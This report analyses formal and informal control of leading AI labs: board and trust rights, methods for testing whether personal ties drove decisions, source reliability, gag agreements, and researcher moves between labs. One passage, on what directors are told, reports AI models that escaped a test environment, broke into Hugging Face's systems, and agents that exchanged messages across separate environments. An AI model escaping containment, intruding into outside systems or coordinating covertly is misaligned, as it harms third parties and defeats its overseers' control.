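# Personal trust and informal networks in the control of AI labs

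## Who formally controls an AI lab, and what the rules leave open

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems. Laws, charters and contracts determine who may appoint their directors, dismiss their chief executives or stop the release of a product. This report calls any such power a formal right. Many of the people who hold these rights have also worked together, invested in one another's companies or shared a home, and some are relatives. Informal influence is any effect a person has on a decision other than by exercising a formal right to make it.

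Formal rights proved a poor guide to the outcome at OpenAI in November 2023. The board had undisputed legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it on 17 November. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The board reversed its own decision. The non-profit at the top of OpenAI had no shareholders who could outvote the board, and no court had intervened.

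### Directors, shareholders and trustees

Shareholders own a company, and those whose shares carry votes elect its board of directors. Investors usually receive shares in return for their money, but some shares carry no votes, so a large investor may have no say in who sits on the board. The board supervises the business, and it hires and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. Most directors have other jobs and learn much of what they know about the company from its executives.

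Directors of an ordinary company owe fiduciary duties, which are obligations of care and loyalty, to its shareholders. Directors of a non-profit owe them to its charitable purpose, and usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter, but the law does not specify how much weight each should get. Judges also apply the business judgment rule, deferring to decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Only shareholders above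 a minimum holding can sue over the balance, and they have the least financial reason to object when directors favor profit.

A trustee holds property for a purpose or for someone else's benefit. At Anthropic, the property is a single share with the right to elect directors, which puts the trustees one step above the board.

### OpenAI

OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls that company. OpenAI accepted the terms of this control in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and the Attorney General promised in return not to object to the restructuring. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, to change its stated mission or, with some exceptions, to create new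 shares that vote on directors. These powers come with a special class of share and are separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, which is a claim on the company's value.

Other shareholders cannot appoint directors and can push back only by removing them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports, based on the company's filings, that removal takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months. Enough investors acting together can therefore remove a director who costs them too much.

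The Foundation has more direct power over safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. According to *Not For Private Gain* (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback. The case is Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its non-profit origins. Ordinarily, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, on the advice of an internal group.

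The weak point is that the same people sit on both boards. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. For nearly everyone else, using the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors would mean dismissing themselves or their colleagues. Not For Private Gain argued that if these directors become loyal mainly to the company, the power becomes "effectively meaningless". The Attorney General required annual training on the two sets of duties and, within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter who serves only on the Foundation's board. Requiring only two such directors seems modest for a conflict built into the structure.

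### Anthropic

Anthropic's present control arrangements date largely from its November 2026 listing on Nasdaq. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two centres of control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors (four of seven). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to fill the other three seats and decide most other shareholder votes.

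The buyers of ordinary shares split the remaining 49.9%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

No single founder controls the special share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer could not replace it all at once. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the balance of power should shift from the founders towards the trustees over the years.

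The trust has four seats, but its position is not fully secure. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), before the listing a large enough majority of investors could remove the trust, a power that the law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call a "kill switch". The new structure gives employees a class of share with votes on a few limited matters, and Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust.

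*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the filing, the trustees choose directors and give advice but have no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, but it is unclear from Anthropic's prospectus who makes the final decision on a release.

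### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Founders control the other three labs through simpler arrangements. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has the same kind of majority at Meta. SpaceX owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), and Elon Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX.

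| Lab | Who chooses the directors | Who can remove them | Who can dismiss the head of the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The Foundation's board; other shareholders by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in twelve months | The company's board |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (four seats); the general vote, in which the founders' share has 50.1% (three seats) | The trust for its four; the general vote for the other three | The company's board |
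| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with Page and Brin in the majority | The same shareholders | Alphabet's management |
| Meta | Meta's shareholders, with Zuckerberg in the majority | The same shareholders | Meta's board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| xAI | SpaceX, as owner | SpaceX | SpaceX, which Musk controls |

Meta and xAI each have one man who can replace anyone who might overrule him, so the formal rules explain most of how these labs are controlled. Personal ties may still affect whom he listens to. At OpenAI and Anthropic, several groups each hold part of the control, and the outcome of a dispute depends much more on how they treat one another.

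### A three-step test

A decision that looks like a favour between friends often has a duller explanation. Three questions, taken in order, help to separate the two:

1. Who held the formal right to make the decision?
2. What would anyone in that position be expected to do, given their legal duties, their incentives and the organisation's dependence on others?
3. What remains unexplained?

Whoever controls something an organisation needs, such as money, computing power or staff, can influence it. This is called resource dependence, and it can look a lot like personal influence. Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that Anthropic has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock, in shares without a general vote, and several suppliers have contracts that govern when Anthropic can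 draw on financing and what happens if it misses rent. If Anthropic's board gave way to one of these companies, dependence could be enough to explain it, without any friendship. Zinner cautions, however, that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

The same reasoning explains much of what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such groups "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers whom a lab cannot easily replace and who also own a share of its future profits. The board stood to lose almost its whole workforce, so it had strong reason to retreat regardless of personal friendships. This does not explain why so many employees took the same side so fast. Money, loyalty to Altman and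 agreement with his plans are all possible reasons.

The answer to the second question depends on how one expects boards to behave. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that boards like OpenAI's will increasingly favour profit under pressure from staff and suppliers. Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite, that directors whom investors cannot remove will overreach and damage both the business and the mission. The first theory makes the firing surprising and the reversal ordinary, while under the second the firing needs much less explanation. Because the starting theory affects how much is left to explain, anyone who claims that a relationship explains a decision should state what they expected without it.

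Personal ties can explain only part of that remainder, and sometimes none of it. Directors also make mistakes, act in haste and follow cautious legal advice. They may know facts that outsiders do not, or they may simply agree with one another. A personal tie is a relationship that exists apart from two people's current offices: kinship, friendship, a shared home or past work together. Two strangers may vote the same way because they both think advanced AI is dangerous. But the effects of shared beliefs and personal ties are hard to separate because similar people tend to form ties, a pattern that sociologists call homophily.

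Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, are brother and sister. The seven co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, and all chose to build a company around the same stated mission. If the siblings vote alike on the founders' share, kinship, money and conviction could each explain it, and the vote alone cannot show which mattered.

Sometimes the formal rules are enough to explain what happened. Kolter's committee had the right to ask for delays and a duty only to the mission, and Kolter, its chair, had no seat on the company's board. It made two formal requests for delay, which is about what one would expect from such a committee. Kolter testified that nobody resisted them, which gives no reason to look for hidden influence in either direction.

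### Where the rules leave room

The formal chain of control ends with whoever chooses the people who hold the rights. Anthropic's trustees elect directors and appoint new trustees, and the founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A charter can require that a trustee have no financial interest in the company, but it is much harder to write a rule about whom the people choosing trustees already know and trust.

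Directors must also decide whom to believe. At OpenAI, the safety committee's chair has a right to receive everything the company regularly shares with its own board, but this is only as useful as what management passes on. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As early as May, staff had noticed agents in separate environments exchanging messages. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, and found no public evidence that the Foundation had dedicated staff to help it oversee the company. Part-time directors without their own investigators have to rely on someone's account, and already knowing someone is a common reason to find them credible.

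The labs' missions are vague enough to support opposite decisions. Anthropic's is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good, and a director could cite it to justify releasing a model quickly or holding it back. OpenAI has a seemingly stricter rule that only the mission counts in matters of "safety and security", but it has not published how it interprets that phrase. Not For Private Gain has asked, for instance, whether the safety committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Where the wording leaves a decision open, directors rely on their own judgement and the views of people they respect.

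Finally, holders of a right can leave it unused. One of the Anthropic directors the trust had elected resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not filled the seat by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). The vacancy left the trust's appointees with three of the six occupied seats, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie. The trust thus went months without the board majority it was entitled to choose, even though no one had taken that right away. The trustees may have had good reasons, such as a slow search or a candidate who withdrew, and nothing on the public record connects the delay to a personal relationship.

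## How to show that a personal tie affected a decision

People in business often prefer to deal with people they already know. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1985) argued in *Economic Action and Social Structure* that this habit runs through the whole modern economy. Economists then mostly treated buyers and sellers as strangers pursuing their own interests, and many sociologists treated people as following rules absorbed from their class or culture. Both accounts leave out the particular people a decision-maker knows and the history they share. Granovetter used "embeddedness" to mean that economic action depends on such relations.

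Mark Granovetter thought personal relations did more to produce trust than contracts or general morality did. What people learn from their own dealings with someone is easy to get, detailed and usually accurate. A person who hopes for more business has a reason to behave well, and long business relations often grow into friendships in which both sides expect honesty. An investor may reasonably back a former colleague over a stranger with the same credentials. The tie would have affected the decision, but only by giving the investor better information, not by leading the investor to do a friend a favour.

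The same trust creates openings for abuse. An embezzler needs colleagues who let him handle the accounts, and large frauds need a team whose members trust one another. In Granovetter's example, diamond dealers make valuable deals with a handshake because their close-knit community quickly hears of any cheating, yet the trade has also had notorious insider thefts. Conflicts also grow larger when each side can call on allies, unless enough people have links to both sides and want to keep the peace.

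Granovetter made no general prediction about whether personal ties bring order or disorder. A friendship between a director and a chief executive is a good reason to look closely at the director's votes. The friendship could make the director too lenient, or the only board member who can tell when the chief executive is bluffing.

### Why a tie is not proof of influence

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts with a parent's question: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Suppose Ian jumps after his friend Joey. Joey may have inspired him. Or they may have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, which comes from the same taste for risk that makes them jump. Or the bridge may be collapsing, so that jumping is sensible for anyone on it. Stopping Joey would help stop Ian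 only if Joey's example influences him.

The same problem arises when directors vote with their friends. Suppose that worry about advanced AI affects both whom directors befriend and how they vote, and that nobody has measured it. If Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's last vote is a clue to how worried he is and, since friends tend to be alike, to how worried Ian is. Ian's worry affects his next vote, so an observer could predict that vote from Joey's even if Joey had no effect on him. Shalizi and Thomas proved that data on ties and behaviour alone cannot separate this kind of homophily from influence. Adjusting for earlier votes does not solve the problem, and adjusting for known traits solves it only if those traits capture everything about the worry that shapes either the friendships or the votes.

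The direction of a friendship does not reliably show whether one person influenced another. Some researchers had hoped to infer influence when, for example, Ian names Joey as a friend, Joey does not name Ian, and Ian's behaviour follows Joey's more than the reverse. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody, and about 77% of them still had this lopsided pattern.

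The opposite mistake, attributing the effects of influence to a shared trait, is also possible. In another simulation, people began with choices made by coin flip and then mostly copied their neighbours. Because similar people were neighbours, the choices came to line up with a trait that had no effect on those choices. Similarly, two AI executives who are said to "simply agree" about risk may be friends who picked up their beliefs from one another. Even if a shared belief explains their votes, the friendship may have shaped that belief.

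Shalizi and Thomas describe an approach by Elwert and Christakis, who compared a person's friend with someone just as similar who could not have influenced that person. At a lab, the comparison might be with a director who holds the same views on AI risk as the chief executive's friend on the board but has no tie to the chief executive. If the two directors vote alike, the friendship probably added little. Boards are small, though, so there will often be no such director.

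Shared incentives can lead people to act alike even if their personal ties had no influence. For example, many of the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in November 2023 could each have been protecting their own stake in the company.

Finding a personal tie after a surprising decision is weak evidence that the tie affected it. People search for connections between those involved, and in a small industry they will nearly always find one. For example, a board of seven contains 21 pairs of directors. If each pair had a 10% chance of having worked, lived or invested together, and the pairs were independent, there would be an 89% chance of finding at least one such pair. The evidence would be stronger if someone had named the tie beforehand and predicted the decision from it.

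### Testing explanations against the details of one case

Statistics are of limited use for explaining a single decision. Political scientists use process tracing instead. They work out what each rival explanation implies about the details of a case, then check those details. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts these checks by how much they can prove.

Suppose an investor on a lab's board votes to give a contract to a company run by a former housemate, and someone alleges favouritism. The tie could have affected the vote only if the investor knew who ran the company. Checking whether the investor knew is a hoop test. Failing it would rule out the allegation, but passing it would add little support, because most people know roughly what their former housemates do. A message sent before the vote, in which the investor insists that the housemate must get the contract whatever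 the price, would be a smoking gun. It would strongly support the allegation, but its absence would mean little, because few people write such things down. A dinner between the two the night before the vote would be what Collier calls a straw in the wind, weak evidence that can't settle the question alone.

How much a fact proves depends on background knowledge. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dead horse trainer had an odd surgical knife. The knife almost proves that he meant to injure the horse if such knives are extremely unusual, but otherwise it only raises suspicion. Similarly, the dinner is stronger evidence if the investor and the housemate had not met for five years than if they eat together every week. Collier suggests starting with a timeline, which also helps rule out supposed causes that came after the decision.

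Rival explanations can be true at the same time, as Collier added in 2019, drawing on work by Sherry Zaks. The investor might have favoured the housemate's company both out of friendship and because no other supplier had chips available. It then helps to ask whether the vote would have gone the same way without the friendship.

### The arithmetic of evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the odds that a personal tie affected a decision. The new odds equal the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the tie affected the decision divided by its probability if the tie did not.

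odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer starts with a 30% chance that the tie mattered, or odds of 3 to 7. Evidence that is twice as likely if the tie mattered as if it didn't changes the odds to 6 to 7, or about 46%. Evidence that is ten times as likely changes them to 30 to 7, or about 81%. The table applies this method to the invented case, using illustrative figures. The hoop test has 95% instead of 100% because records are incomplete.

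| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the tie mattered | Chance of finding it if not | Probability that the tie mattered, if found | The same, if a search fails to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner before the vote (straw in the wind) | 60% | 30% | 46% | 20% |
| Investor knew who ran the company (hoop) | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Message insisting on the housemate (smoking gun) | 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |

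An observer who began at 5% would reach only about 34% after finding the message. People who disagree about how common favouritism is can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same message.

Two independent clues, each twice as likely if the tie mattered, would together raise the probability that it did from 30% to about 63%. If the second clue only repeats the first, the probability stays at the 46% reached after the first clue. This matters in practice because much writing about AI labs recycles the same reports. Fortune (2025) noted that media outlets had already published much of the information in the "OpenAI Files", a compilation about the company's leadership and governance. Such a compilation is useful for finding evidence, but a reader who has already counted the original reports should not count them again.

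These numbers look more exact than they are. Fairfield and Charman, in *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, warn that putting figures on qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They think doing so is most useful for locating a disagreement. Two people who disagree about the investor may find that they differ only on how often innocent people send messages like that one.

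### What each kind of source can prove

The ranking below is for evidence about why someone made a decision. For other questions, such as who owns which shares, a securities filing would come first.

| Source, strongest first | What it can establish | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and notes written at the time | What someone knew or wanted before the outcome | People vent and posture; outsiders usually see a selection |
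| Sworn testimony | A first-hand account that opposing lawyers have challenged | Faded memory; witnesses with a stake in the result |
| Securities filings | Holdings, board seats and large deals with insiders or their close family | Lawyers write them to limit liability, and they rarely cover motives |
| Voluntary disclosures | What an organisation is willing to state publicly | The organisation chooses what to leave out |
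| Named interviews | One person's account, open to contradiction | Loyalty, grievance or self-interest |
| Anonymous reporting | Events that nobody will describe openly | Readers cannot judge the source's motives |
| Maps built from public profiles | That two people had the same employer or school | Profiles are incomplete and do not record how close people were |

Even a very revealing message can leave open whether a personal tie affected a decision. *Opinion Regarding Access to Trial Materials* (Laster, 2025), a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, describes a dispute about shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI. Iqbaljit Kahlon ran a fund that was buying SpaceX shares, and the Chinese company Leo Group invested $50 million in it. Kahlon approved the wording of Leo Group's announcement of the investment. When SpaceX's finance chief complained about the press coverage, Kahlon blamed Leo Group and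 did not mention his approval. The court found that he wanted to preserve his relationship with SpaceX, and it cited his text message predicting that SpaceX was "gonna blame leo" and that he "should be fine".

The message is strong evidence that the relationship affected what Kahlon told SpaceX. But investing in SpaceX was also his main business. Wanting to keep a valued contact and wanting to keep earning money would have led to the same message, so it can't be used to distinguish a personal tie from resource dependence.

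Witnesses under oath risk punishment for lying, and opposing lawyers can question them. Testimony can also bring out facts that a company has not volunteered, such as Kolter's account of the delays his committee requested at OpenAI. But it still depends on memory and honesty. Two weeks into the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no conclusive document and quoted the judge as saying that the case came down to whom the jurors would believe. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), the jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, which did not require them to fully decide whom to believe. The verdict is therefore poor evidence about which side described OpenAI's history correctly.

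Private companies have to publish far less than listed ones, so outsiders often depend on what these companies choose to disclose. After Altman's return to OpenAI, the law firm WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, along with the board's conclusion that Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder, were "the right leaders". The published material did not explain how the investigators had weighed conflicting accounts. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI had not disclosed details of an audit committee set up to review directors' and officers' potential conflicts of interest. The letter relies partly on press reports, so it should not count as separate confirmation of them.

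Anonymous accounts are stronger evidence when documents accompany them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than 100 people and reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos for their *New Yorker* investigation of Altman. Readers can use the memos to check whether people held an opinion at the time or formed it later, but they still have to consider the compilers' motives. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) points out that the compilers included Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later left to found their own AI companies.

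### Agreements that keep insiders quiet

Former employees are among the few people who have seen how personal relations affect decisions inside a lab. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even truthfully, and a confidentiality agreement bars them from revealing protected information, whether or not it is critical of the company.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. Altman replied that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation'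 in OpenAI exit agreements*). Gizmodo noted that some documents containing such provisions reportedly carried the signatures of Altman and other executives.

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their earned shares, and it released most of them from the ban on criticising the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them, according to its statement to CNBC, quoted by Quartz. Senior people seem the most likely to have negotiated such terms, and they are also the most likely to have seen how the company made its largest decisions.

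These agreements make silence hard to interpret. If a former executive would keep quiet whether or not a friendship had swayed a decision, the silence has a likelihood ratio of one and the 30% estimate stays at 30%. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders also could not tell whose silence to discount. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, listed former staff who might still be bound. The list had to be corrected after three people reported that they had never signed and a fourth reported that OpenAI had released her.

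Confidentiality agreements can bias the record for or against a decision-maker. People who refuse to sign one, or who risk their shares to speak, probably have stronger grievances than most of their former colleagues, so the record may lack many ordinary critical accounts and include too many of the angriest ones. It may also lack mundane explanations that would clear someone, because the agreements cover those too.

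Workers released from a ban on criticism still have confidentiality duties. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that three dismissed OpenAI workers said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI replied that they had mishandled sensitive information. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the researchers feared that the dismissals would deter others from raising concerns. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Labs also largely control what the public learns about their boardroom disputes until someone sues.

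### Documents that lawyers choose

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would never publish. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about Altman's firing because they were relevant to his claims (Eslinger, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*, 2025). Giving documents to an opponent does not make them public, however. The release rule in the U.S. District Court's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) covered only exhibits the court admitted, which lawyers had to release by 3 p.m. on the day of admission. The judge also closed a key hearing to the public (Daily Journal, *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead*, 2026).

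Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, has a similar limit. Laster explains that the public there has no right to see material that the parties exchanged but never filed or used in court. Lawyers choose what to use based on the claims in the case. Musk's claims concerned a charitable trust and fraud, so a message showing that an old friendship had decided a board appointment would have become public only if it helped one side with those claims.

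Lawyers also choose where a quotation starts and stops. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted Brockman's private notes when she sent the case to trial, and Fortune (2026) called them the most damaging single piece of evidence for Musk's fraud claim. OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking and printed longer passages in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). For example, Musk's filing quoted notes of a call to show that he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic. In the longer passage, Musk was asking how to turn the non-profit into some kind of company that would still fit that description. OpenAI's selection deserves the same caution, because the company chose which entries to print and made its own cuts.

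A lawsuit between two well-funded sides partly corrects for selective quotation, because each side has a reason to publish the context that the other left out. A damaging quotation that still has no convincing reply after a full trial is therefore stronger evidence than the same quotation in an opening complaint. But neither side has much reason to publish messages that would embarrass both, and there may be quite a few of these if the opponents were once friends and colleagues.

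## How careers link the labs

Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later opposed each other in court. Semafor called their case "a family squabble within the new AI aristocracy". Most leading labs have some history of this kind, because their founders trained at the same few places and then moved between them.

Many of the people who link the labs started at Google Brain, which Google has since merged with DeepMind. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a University of Salford study, traces how its researchers moved to other labs. Ilya Sutskever left to co-found OpenAI. Dario Amodei spent less than a year at Google Brain before joining OpenAI in July 2016, and Chris Olah, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz later made the same move. OpenAI then became the main source of founders for new labs.

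| Company | Founded | Where founders had worked | Later moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | Jan Leike and John Schulman joined from OpenAI in 2024; Schulman soon left for Thinking Machines |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI (Elon Musk, Kyle Kosic); DeepMind and OpenAI (Igor Babuschkin) | Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024; Babuschkin left in 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI (Ilya Sutskever) | Co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta |
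| Thinking Machines Lab | 2024–25 | OpenAI | Andrew Tulloch left for Meta; Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Lilian Weng returned to OpenAI |

Some career links between labs do not involve OpenAI. Former DeepMind researchers have founded more than a dozen companies since 2021, according to Semafor. Arthur Mensch, who had worked at DeepMind, started the French lab Mistral AI with two researchers from Meta.

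### The group that left to found Anthropic

Personal ties helped bring the Amodeis into OpenAI. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation republished by To Vima, Dario and Daniela Amodei shared a house in San Francisco in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy. Karnofsky later married Daniela and sat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who knew Daniela from the payments company Stripe, often visited the house. He had already tried to recruit Dario, who joined in mid-2016, and later recruited Daniela.

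These friendships did not prevent conflict. Dario, as research director, did not want Brockman on the language-model project that Daniela co-led, and Altman tried but failed to find Brockman a place on it. Altman later accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied. When a group formed around Dario in late 2020, Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Dario replied that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

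The journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for an account in *The Atlantic* of the split. 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, describes how seven people used a secret Slack group to plan which researchers to bring, where to raise money and how many chips they would need. They called their talks with OpenAI "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many employees the group could take, how long each side would agree not to poach the other's staff, whether the group could take research materials, and whether they could criticise each other in public.

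OpenAI had a formal right to protect its confidential documents, but it could not make anyone stay. California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. The seven announced their resignations at a staff meeting in December 2020. According to the *Journal*, the two Amodeis and nearly a dozen others eventually left.

Fletcher and Khan attribute the departure to disagreement over safety. The *Journal* adds disputes about power and credit, while another summary of Roose's article, 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, says Amodei left mainly because he distrusted OpenAI's management, especially Altman. These explanations could all be true. Both investigations relied heavily on insiders, some of whom may have spoken to both sets of reporters.

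Jan Leike's later move from OpenAI to Anthropic is partly comparable. Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling much more capable AI, left in May 2024, said publicly that safety had fallen behind product work, and joined Anthropic. Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do. Leike was not part of the 2020 group, but he had an earlier tie to it. While at DeepMind, he had co-written a 2017 paper with Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, another Anthropic co-founder, so shared beliefs may not be the only reason he chose Anthropic.

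### Why colleagues leave together

Outsiders cannot see much of the work of building a large AI model. A paper may list dozens of authors without showing who found the fault that was ruining a training run. Former colleagues know who found it, and they also know who is pleasant to work with when everyone is tired late at night.

Leaving together reduces each person's risk. A researcher may want to join a new lab only if people who can run its computing systems and raise money are coming too. A private discussion lets everyone find out who would come before anyone resigns. Once a few important people leave, the old job becomes less attractive to those who depended on them, so others can follow even if they feel little loyalty to the people who left.

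Someone who follows a former manager to a job with lower pay, fewer chips and worse prospects probably values the relationship. Following that manager to a better-paid job isn't evidence of loyalty, because the pay alone could explain the move.

People also take their working methods with them when they change labs. At OpenAI, Jared Kaplan studied how a model's performance improves with its size, data and computing power. That research became the foundation of Anthropic's strategy for building larger models. Olah took his research on how neural networks operate internally from Google Brain to OpenAI and then Anthropic. Fletcher and Khan suggest that these moves lead the labs to converge on similar designs, tests and ideas about safety. Their hypothesis is plausible, but published research and competition for the same customers would also make labs more alike.

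### Thinking Machines and the return to OpenAI

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with several people who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The company raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Six months later, three members of the founding team returned to OpenAI within a few days.

On Monday 12 January 2026, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, who had already been talking to OpenAI, met Murati together. *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines keep Valley on the edge* reports that they were deeply unhappy with the direction of the company, which was behind its rivals in releasing products and was struggling to raise money. Contrary Research adds that they proposed giving Zoph, the chief technology officer, the final say over technical decisions. Murati answered that she was unhappy with his recent productivity.

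On Wednesday Murati told her staff at a meeting that she had dismissed Zoph. Metz and Schoenholz resigned by Slack message before it ended, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had hired all three.

The companies explained the dismissal differently. Woo and Palazzolo's *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation* cites a person familiar with the matter who said Murati's stated reasons were poor performance and speaking with competitors. WIRED's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* reports that Thinking Machines' leaders also alleged serious misconduct the previous year and raised concerns that Zoph might have shared confidential information with competitors.

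Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, disputed this account in a memo to her staff. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving and that Murati had then fired him, according to Sources' *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, whose reporter saw the memo. She also wrote that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. In public she said that the hiring had "been in the works for several weeks", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reported. Zoph and the two companies did not comment on the record to Fortune.

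Zoph says he contacted Altman about returning as early as October 2025, before he was dismissed, so the dismissal cannot be what first led him to look elsewhere. The timing does not resolve the misconduct allegation, because someone can plan to leave a company and also give it grounds to dismiss him.

Money and computing power could explain much of the move, even if friendship played no part. Kahn and Goldman (2026) point out in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that established labs could offer more cash, shares that staff might sell sooner, and better access to chips. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also suggested that Simo saw a chance to disrupt a rival's fundraising, though this was one unnamed person's interpretation.

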